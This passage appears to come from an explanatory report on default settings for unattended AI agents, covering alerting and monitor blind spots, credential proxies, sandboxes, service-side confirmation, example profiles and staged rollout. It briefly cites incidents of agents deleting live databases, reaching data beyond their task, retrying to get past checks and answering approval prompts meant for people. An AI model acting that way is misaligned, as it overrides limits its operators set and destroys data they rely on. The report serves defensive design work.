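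OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A similar rule would probably have led responders to pause the run on 27 June, because they knew the activity was real. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert.

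### What monitoring costs and misses

A stricter rule for pausing also makes false alarms more disruptive. If a monitor raises 20 false alarms a night and the agent does something dangerous once every ten nights, the on-call engineer gets 200 false alarms for every real one. Checking them takes 100 minutes a night at five minutes each, and the engineer may soon treat them the way developers treat permission prompts. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. An operator can page the engineer only for severe alerts and leave the rest for the morning, but then a failure that looks minor continues all night.

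Reviewing whole sequences takes a lot of computation. A monitor that rereads a run from the beginning after each of 1,000 steps reads 500,500 steps in total. Rereading only every 50 steps reduces the total to 10,500, but a harmful sequence can continue for up to 49 more steps before the next check. Reusing earlier computation can reduce the work in both cases. Searching old records is expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, though few companies will ever have that much to search.

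A complete log also copies much of the private information that the agent reads. The shop could store an order number instead of the customer's address and complaint, but an investigator might then not be able to tell whether text in the complaint had misled the agent. Deleting logs early protects customers' privacy but also destroys evidence. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have had no record of the Medicare access by the time it looked. Its current review goes back to November 2025.

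A monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent mistakes a live database for a test copy in one run out of 1,000, and a second model monitoring it misses 10% of these errors. If their mistakes are independent, one run in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. But if the monitor uses the same model and receives the same misleading database name, it might miss 80%, which raises the rate to one in 1,250. A simple program that counts the rows in the orders table doesn't rely on either model's interpretation of the name. It can page an engineer if the count falls from 20,000 to zero overnight, but by then only a backup can restore the orders.

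## Which default settings should differ, and at what cost?

An unattended run lacks the protections of a coding session, so it needs stricter settings, checks by the services it uses, or human review before its work takes effect.

The table lists a suggested starting value for each setting in both kinds of run. "Documented" means that Anthropic or OpenAI ships or recommends the unattended value, and "tested" means that an experiment measured its effect. "Inferred" means that the value follows from the differences between the two kinds of run but has not been tested directly.

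| Setting | Coding session | Unattended production run | Reason for the change | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered requests | Ask the developer | Refuse, record the refusal and run a clean-up script | Nobody can answer | Some tasks stay unfinished | Refusal documented, clean-up inferred |
| File access | Read and edit the project | Read what the task needs, write to a throwaway copy | Nobody reviews edits as they happen | Somebody has to list the files and collect the output | Documented |
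| Network access | Common development sites, with a prompt for others | Named destinations only, through a proxy | Nobody can stop a leak in progress | Jobs fail when they need an unlisted site | Documented, and tested for a complete cut-off |
| Credentials | The developer's, without production passwords | A separate identity for each job, with few permissions and an expiry time | The agent can't misuse access it lacks | Setup, renewal and failed jobs | Documented |
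| Project configuration | Load it once the developer trusts the folder | Load only a copy that the operator controls | A stranger may have written it | The agent loses useful project instructions | Documented, and the risk tested |
| Irreversible actions | The developer confirms | The target service refuses, delays or asks a separate approver | The agent can answer a prompt meant for a person | Slower work, and a service that supports it | Inferred from incidents |
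| Retries | The developer interrupts | Stop after three refusals, and guard payments against duplicates | Each attempt is another chance to get past a check | Some jobs stop that could have recovered | Documented for Codex with Auto-review, otherwise inferred |
| Steps, time and spending | Loose limits | Fixed limits, enforced outside the agent | Nobody is there to notice a loop | Long jobs may stop just before they finish | Steps and spending documented, time inferred |
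| Logging | A transcript on the laptop | A complete log stored elsewhere, with alerts and a named owner | The log is the only witness | Storage, private data and false alarms | Export documented, alerts inferred from incidents |

The coding values are meant for a developer's machine that can't reach a live system. If the machine can reach one, the unattended values for credentials and irreversible actions are the better choice.

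### Credentials outside the agent's reach

A credential can be limited in what it permits and in how long it lasts. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, while a shorter lifetime reduces how long a thief can use a stolen credential. A token stolen at 2:05 from a job whose access ends at 2:30 works for another 25 minutes, whereas a permanent token works until someone revokes it.

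In Claude Code's cloud sessions, according to Anthropic, the user's GitHub credential stays on the company's servers, and the machine that runs the agent holds only a short-lived credential for that session. A proxy program relays requests between the agent and the outside, adding the GitHub credential to each request and rejecting any request to delete a branch. The session can update only the branches that GitHub's own rules allow, but if the user can bypass a rule, so can the agent.

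OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex's cloud version lets a setup script use the project's passwords to install software, then removes the passwords before the agent starts. For automated jobs on other machines, OpenAI recommends an API key instead of a person's account login because a key is easier to create and replace, although somebody still has to replace it.

Operators can build a similar proxy for other services. In the guide to secure deployment from Anthropic, it works in four steps:

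1. The agent sends a request that contains no password.
2. The proxy, which runs outside the agent's environment, checks whether the destination is on a list of permitted ones.
3. The proxy adds the password and forwards the request.
4. The proxy records the request for later review.

Keeping a password behind a proxy prevents the agent from leaking it, but the agent can still use the password through the proxy. If PocketOS had put its token behind a proxy that forwarded every request to Railway, the deletion would still have gone through. The proxy therefore has to check the operation as well as the destination.

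Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read only the destination. To inspect a request or add a password to it, the proxy has to decrypt it, and the operator has to install the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and connect directly, so the network has to block every other route.

The web shop could avoid the decryption by giving its refund agent a custom tool that accepts an order number and an amount. A separate service would hold the payment password, check the order and make the payment. Somebody has to write and maintain that service, but it only has to check one kind of request.

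### Containers and virtual machines

Isolation limits what an agent can damage on the machine where it runs. Operating-system sandboxes and ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but Anthropic warns in its guide that this doesn't automatically make it safer, because its security depends on the software that runs it.

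Startup time is a weak reason to avoid virtual machines for overnight jobs. According to the guide, Firecracker, a system for small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. The preparation required is a bigger drawback. The software consultancy Scott Logic says that adapting a development environment to containers can be simple, a lot of work or not reasonably feasible, depending on the project.

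The isolation boundary should surround the whole agent framework. Scott Logic found that, by default, commands in Claude Code's shell sandbox can read the entire computer and receive its environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* notes that the agent's own file tools don't run inside that sandbox. In the setups Anthropic's guide describes, Claude Code itself runs inside the container or virtual machine.

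Inside the boundary, an operator can restore some of a coding session's reversibility. An overlay filesystem keeps the agent's edits in a separate layer until somebody applies or discards them. Codex protects a project's history by making the `.git` folder read-only, even when the agent may edit the rest of the project. The agent therefore needs extra permission to commit its work.

A network allowlist has a weakness similar to the proxy's. If it permits GitHub so that the agent can download code, the agent may also be able to upload private data there. A container doesn't protect a remote database if the agent can connect to the database with a valid password.

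### Confirmation by the target service

The service that holds the data can check an action no matter which program requests it. For example, the web shop's database host could require confirmation before it emptied a database. It would record the agent's request, describe the effect to a named engineer, and wait for the engineer to answer through an account that the agent's credentials can't reach. If the engineer approved, the host would run exactly that request, and only if the database hadn't since changed in a way that mattered.

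Codex always requires approval for a call to an outside tool that is labelled as destructive. This check depends on the tool's maker labelling it correctly, and because it is part of the agent framework, it doesn't apply to other programs that have the same password.

Separate confirmation takes time and may leave a job half-finished overnight. A service can use a delay instead if the loss is recoverable, as Railway now does for deletions. A delay doesn't help with a disclosure or a payment that the recipient can spend at once. The service needs a limit on the amount or a list of permitted recipients for these.

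The support for service-side checks comes mostly from incidents like PocketOS, where it is easy to see how a check would have worked. Nobody has measured how many losses these checks prevent across many companies, or how often approvers confirm the wrong request.

### Settings that somebody has to switch on

An operator who hosts Claude Code as a service also has to add limits that a developer would otherwise provide. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* says a session never times out by itself. The operator can limit the number of turns, and Anthropic's example for one-off tasks uses 20. But a single turn can start a script that runs for hours, so the operator also needs a timer in the scheduler or container.

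The budget has to cover everything the agent can buy. A small container costs about $0.05 an hour, or $0.40 for eight hours, while the model's tokens for one long session can cost several dollars. If the agent can also rent eight graphics processors at $3 an hour each, it can spend another $192 over an eight-hour night without using any of the token budget.

Turning off project configuration takes more than one setting. An operator can tell the Agent SDK to load no settings from files, but Claude Code's automatic memory (its notes from earlier sessions) still loads unless the operator disables it separately.

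Both companies leave log export off by default. When an operator turns it on, Codex hides prompt text, and the Agent SDK leaves out both prompts and tool call inputs. A log without those inputs could show that the refund tool ran but not which order it refunded. Within its own company, OpenAI (2026) records users' prompts, which makes investigations easier but means storing more private information.

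A throwaway container destroys its local transcript when it closes, so the operator needs a copy elsewhere. If the Agent SDK can't deliver part of the transcript to outside storage, it drops that part, reports an error and lets the agent continue. This may be acceptable for a bug-fixing job, but if the agent handles refunds, the operator could stop it when the error appears.

### Settings for three agents

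The following settings are for a test fixer that runs in CI, a research agent that runs experiments overnight, and an agent that handles customers' refund requests. The numbers are illustrative.

| Setting | CI test fixer | Overnight research agent | Customer-refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered requests | Refuse, and mark the job as failed | Refuse, skip that experiment and continue with the next | Queue the case for staff and tell the customer when to expect a reply |
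| File access | Edit a throwaway copy of the repository | Read shared data, write only to its own folder | None |
| Network access | The model provider only, once setup has installed the packages | The model provider, package sites, research papers and the lab's job scheduler | The model provider and the refund service |
| Credentials | Read access to one repository | An account that can start jobs and cancel only its own | Access to the orders of the customer who has logged in |
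| Project configuration | From the main branch, never from a proposed change | A fixed copy that the lab maintains | None from files |
| Irreversible actions | Unavailable; a person merges the fix | No deletion of shared data and no publishing | The refund service pays up to £50 once for each returned item; staff decide the rest |
| Retries | Three attempts at a fix; stop after three refusals | Restart a failed experiment twice; stop after three refusals | Repeat a failed lookup once; repeat a payment only with the same identifier; hand over after one refusal |
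| Limits | 20 turns, 30 minutes and £5 | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., 2,000 turns, and £100 including rented computers | 20 turns, 10 minutes and £1 per conversation; £10,000 in refunds a day |
| Logging | Commands, test results and the proposed change | Every job it starts, with an alert when spending reaches £80 | Every refund with its order number and the rule applied, compared with the orders each night |

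The test fixer can do useful work without permission to change the shared repository. Codex中文官方文档, a Chinese-language copy of OpenAI's documentation, describes a way to do this with two jobs. Codex runs in the first job with read access and saves its edits as a patch, a file that lists the changes. The second job applies the patch and opens a pull request. It can write to the repository but doesn't receive the key for the model. The tests should run before the second job, because they execute whatever code the patch contains.

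To protect the machine that runs the job, OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* by default removes administrator rights before Codex starts, and nobody can restore them during the job. OpenAI also recommends limiting who can start the job and running Codex as the last step so that later steps don't inherit unexpected changes.

The research agent needs more freedom because its operator can't list every command an experiment will require. It can run any code inside its own virtual machine. The lab's scheduler enforces the limits that protect other people, such as which jobs the agent can cancel and how much computing time it can buy. When the run ends at 7 a.m., the scheduler stops any experiments the agent left running.

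The refund agent doesn't need a shell or file access. Anthropic advises operators to check a user's identity before the request reaches the agent, so the agent can't let a customer in by mistake. If a typical day brings 200 refunds of £40, the £8,000 total fits under the £10,000 cap with some room. The cap would stop a loop of repeated payments but not two wrong refunds a day, so the nightly comparison is also necessary. During a busy sale, the cap might make honest customers wait until the next day for their refunds.

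A single "production profile" for all three agents would be too loose or too strict. Choosing the loosest value for each setting would give the refund agent a shell, internet access and nine hours to work. Choosing the strictest would prevent the test fixer from editing files and stop the research agent after ten minutes. The three can share a few requirements, such as an outside log, a named owner and a way to revoke access, but the other settings depend on each agent's job.

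### Separate profiles, strict defaults or automated review

Companies can keep separate profiles for each environment, make every environment equally strict, or rely on automated review everywhere.

Codex already supports named profiles, and OpenAI tests different configurations internally by team, user group and environment. More profiles mean more settings to maintain, and a job can start with the wrong profile. In the Prisma incident, a profile called "development" would still have applied even though the agent had the live database's address. It is safer to choose the profile by what the job's credentials can reach.

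The argument for equally strict defaults starts with the best-known accidents. The Replit, PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and Prisma losses all involved agents working for a developer with access to live data. A developer's laptop may be as dangerous as a production server and is often less well protected.

Apache Magpie takes this view for developers whose agents handle unpublished security reports. Its setup starts Claude Code without the passwords that are in the developer's usual environment, limits which files shell commands can reach, blocks the agent's file tools from accessing secrets, and asks for confirmation before anything becomes visible to others. Most of these measures would work equally well in unattended runs, but the confirmation step wouldn't, because it needs somebody to answer.

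Stricter settings don't always cause more interruptions. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that letting sandboxed commands run without approval reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. The sandbox limits what each command can do, so the developer has fewer commands to judge. But developers experiment with new tools and unfamiliar sites, so a network allowlist that suits a fixed nightly job would often interrupt them.

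Automated review is the easiest of the three to apply everywhere, since one reviewer can handle many kinds of task. It can also keep a run going after a refusal. OpenAI says that in its internal use, Codex finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of the cases where the reviewer refuses an action. But both companies' reviewers let some dangerous actions through.

OpenAI's deployment combines the approaches. Auto-review handles many requests, but administrators require Codex to stay in a read-only or workspace sandbox, and users can't override this. Codex can reach listed domains without approval but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI gives no error or incident rates for this arrangement, so the example doesn't show how safe it is.

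Coding sessions and unattended production should probably share strict minimum settings for credentials, secrets and irreversible actions, but have separate defaults for approval, network access and limits. Automated review can then catch some of the mistakes that these settings allow.

### Do strict defaults stay strict?

A strict default protects only those who keep it. In their May 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues classify agent systems by what they allow before anybody configures them:

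| Default stance | What it means | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Everything runs until the user restricts it | Aider, Copilot CLI's YOLO mode, Cursor's Auto-Run |
| Partial | Common actions run, and riskier ones need approval | Claude Code's ask mode, Cursor's usual settings |
| Closed | Actions need configuration or trust first | Codex's workspace sandbox, Gemini CLI's restricted mode, Copilot CLI's folder trust |
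| Tiered | Different layers have different defaults | OpenClaw, Amazon Bedrock |

The paper claims that every public incident it collected came from a default-open system. This is weaker evidence for closed defaults than it sounds. Users switch on YOLO mode and Auto-Run themselves, so an accident in either mode began with a user's choice, not a default. The only incident the paper names to support the claim is Replit's, and Replit's agent isn't in the paper's table of default stances. The paper also doesn't compare the number of incidents with how much people used each kind of system.

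The categories also hide differences within a product. Codex counts as closed, but its usual setting lets the agent edit the project and run commands there without asking. Gemini CLI also counts as closed, but its headless mode trusted folders automatically until Google corrected this in April 2026. A company planning an unattended run has to check the headless mode separately.

Wang and colleagues also observe that users of closed systems are the most likely to loosen their settings and later forget the changes. The researchers relied on papers, documentation and public reports and conducted no user studies, so they can't say how often this happens. Anthropic's figures on the growth of allow rules are consistent with this observation, but they don't measure whether users remembered their rules.

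The effect is plausible because loosening a setting solves an immediate problem, while nothing reminds anyone to reverse it. Most of the systems in the paper let users widen an agent's access during a session but not narrow it again. An operator could give each exception an expiry date. For example, permission to access a new site for one migration could end after a week unless somebody renewed it. Some jobs would then fail because nobody renewed a permission they still needed.

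Claude Code no longer fits its place in the table, because its interactive sessions now start in auto mode. Developers see fewer prompts in auto mode, so they may have less reason to write broad allow rules, but Anthropic hasn't published a comparison.

### Widening autonomy in stages

A team doesn't have to choose an agent's final permissions before it has seen the agent work. Harmonic Security's *Securing Codex Best Practice*, from a security vendor, starts with a small approved group and a read-only sandbox by default. After a pilot, the agent can write to a project but still can't read stored passwords. For the web shop's refund agent, the stages could be:

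| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Decides real cases, but the refund service discards its requests | Its decisions match those of careful staff, and an independent check finds few errors |
| Recommendations only | Proposes refunds that staff approve | Staff still catch errors that the team has planted |
| Small share | Pays 5% of eligible refunds | The nightly check works, and duplicates, complaints and losses stay within a set limit |
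| Wider use | Pays most small refunds | The results hold through busy periods, and staff have practised stopping the agent |

In the recommendation stage, agreement between staff and the agent can be misleading, because staff may approve whatever it suggests. The team can reduce this problem by having staff decide a sample of cases before seeing the agent's answer.

A team can set the agent's maximum error rate by comparing the cost of an error with the cost of having staff do the work. Suppose a member of staff earns £20 an hour and spends three minutes on a refund, which costs £1, and a wrong refund costs £50. If staff made no mistakes and the agent cost nothing to run, it would break even at an error rate of 2%. The team might require a rate below 0.5%, to leave a margin for complaints and undetected errors.

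About 600 independent refunds without an error would support that limit, by the same calculation as for the 720 injection attempts (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A dry run on all 200 daily refunds would provide 600 cases in three days. The small-share stage would take 60 days because it handles only ten refunds a day.

The dry run is therefore better for measuring decisions, while the small share reveals problems that appear only with real payments, such as duplicates or customers who learn to mislead the agent. Three days may also be too short to include unusual cases, even if they contain many refunds.

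This method fails for rare and irreversible actions. If an agent changes the live database 100 times a year, the team would need about 3,000 changes without a loss, or 30 years of data, to support a 0.1% limit on the loss rate. Instead, the team should use the agent's credentials to attempt a deletion on a copy with the same permissions, confirm that the service refuses it, and test restoring a backup. The team can run both tests before the agent's first live run.

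Permission to move to a wider stage shouldn't be permanent. A new model, tool or framework update can change how the agent behaves, so earlier results may no longer apply. The team could return to the dry run after such a change, and have the refund service switch automatically to recommendations if the nightly check finds too many errors. Repeating the dry run slows updates, and the team needs enough staff to handle refunds while the agent is restricted.

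### Who should set the default?

Whoever has both the information and the power to enforce the setting should be responsible for it. Reid and colleagues make the related point that, in systems of several agents, a company can control the agents it runs itself but has to rely on shared rules or other organisations when those agents work beyond its boundaries.

The framework maker knows whether a run is interactive and can make every unanswered request fail safely. It can also refuse to load untrusted configuration and warn the operator when there is no time or spending limit, but it can't know which of a company's databases is live. Its interests may also differ from the operator's, because extra setup can discourage people from using a product. Scott Logic suggests that current defaults appear to favour ease of use and successful tasks.

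The deployer, the company that runs the agent, should choose the credentials, network destinations and budget, and decide when the agent moves to a wider stage, because it knows what the job is for and which systems matter. One named person should be responsible for these decisions and have the authority to stop the agent. A central security team can set the outer limits, as OpenAI's administrators do, and the people who run each job can choose stricter settings within them.

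Of the three, only the service provider can enforce a delay or a separate confirmation on every request it receives. It can also offer tokens with narrow permissions and explain clearly what each allows. At PocketOS, the founder didn't know that his token could delete storage, so relying on him to restrict the agent's use of it would have achieved little.

Keeping deleted data for 48 hours adds to the provider's storage costs, which customers may not want to pay for. Some customers also need data erased immediately for privacy reasons. The provider could let those customers waive the delay, as long as the agent can't waive it using its own credentials.
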